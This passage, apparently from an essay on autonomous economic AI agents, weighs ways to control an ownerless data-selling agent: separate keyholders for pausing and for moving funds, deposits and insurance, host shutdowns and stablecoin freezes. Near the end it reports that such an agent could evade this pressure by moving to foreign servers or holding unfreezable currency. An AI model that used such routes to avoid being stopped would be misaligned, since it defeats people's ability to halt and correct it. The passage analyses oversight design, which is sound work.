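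Part of this conflict disappears if the power to stop an agent is separate from the power to spend its money. The code could let any one of three keyholders pause sales immediately, but require two of them to move funds. Suppose each keyholder is unreachable 20% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that nobody can pause the agent is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If pausing also required two people, it would fail

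3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10.4%

of the time. The drawback is that a single dishonest keyholder could halt an honest agent. For an agent that sells data, this seems a price worth paying, since a needless pause usually does less harm than a theft. It would be a poor arrangement for an agent meant to keep running when powerful people want it stopped.

Deposits and insurance compensate victims but don't stop the agent. *The Agent Economy* (2026) recommends making the person who creates or runs an agent liable at first, then moving gradually to insurance and deposits. It objects that people who are liable for their agents would control them tightly, though many customers would see that as an advantage. A 500-euro deposit would fully refund only 12 buyers of a worthless 40-euro file. An insurer could cover more, but would probably want to know who had bought the policy and have a way to stop the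 agent, which would bring back much of the outside control.

Outside pressure works even on an agent whose builders made no such concessions, and authorities wouldn't have to find its owner first. A host can shut down the machine the agent runs on. Circle and Tether, which issue the two main dollar tokens, already freeze tokens when sanctions authorities ask them to, according to Allen and colleagues. Hu and Fangting expect ownerless agents to be controlled in this way, with websites refusing to list them and data services refusing to supply them.

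Qu and colleagues reply that such pressure would make self-sovereign agents rarer but would not eliminate them. An agent could move to another country's servers or hold a currency that no company can freeze. Both moves would have drawbacks. If the data-set seller switched currencies, for example, it would lose customers who pay only in dollar tokens, and its reserve might fall sharply in value just before it had to pay for hosting.

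The same pressure gives a few companies power over honest agents, which many supporters wanted to avoid. If an issuer froze an honest agent's money by mistake, a firm that owned the agent could appeal on its behalf. A self-sovereign agent would need a person willing to take up its case, or an issuer willing to respond to it directly.
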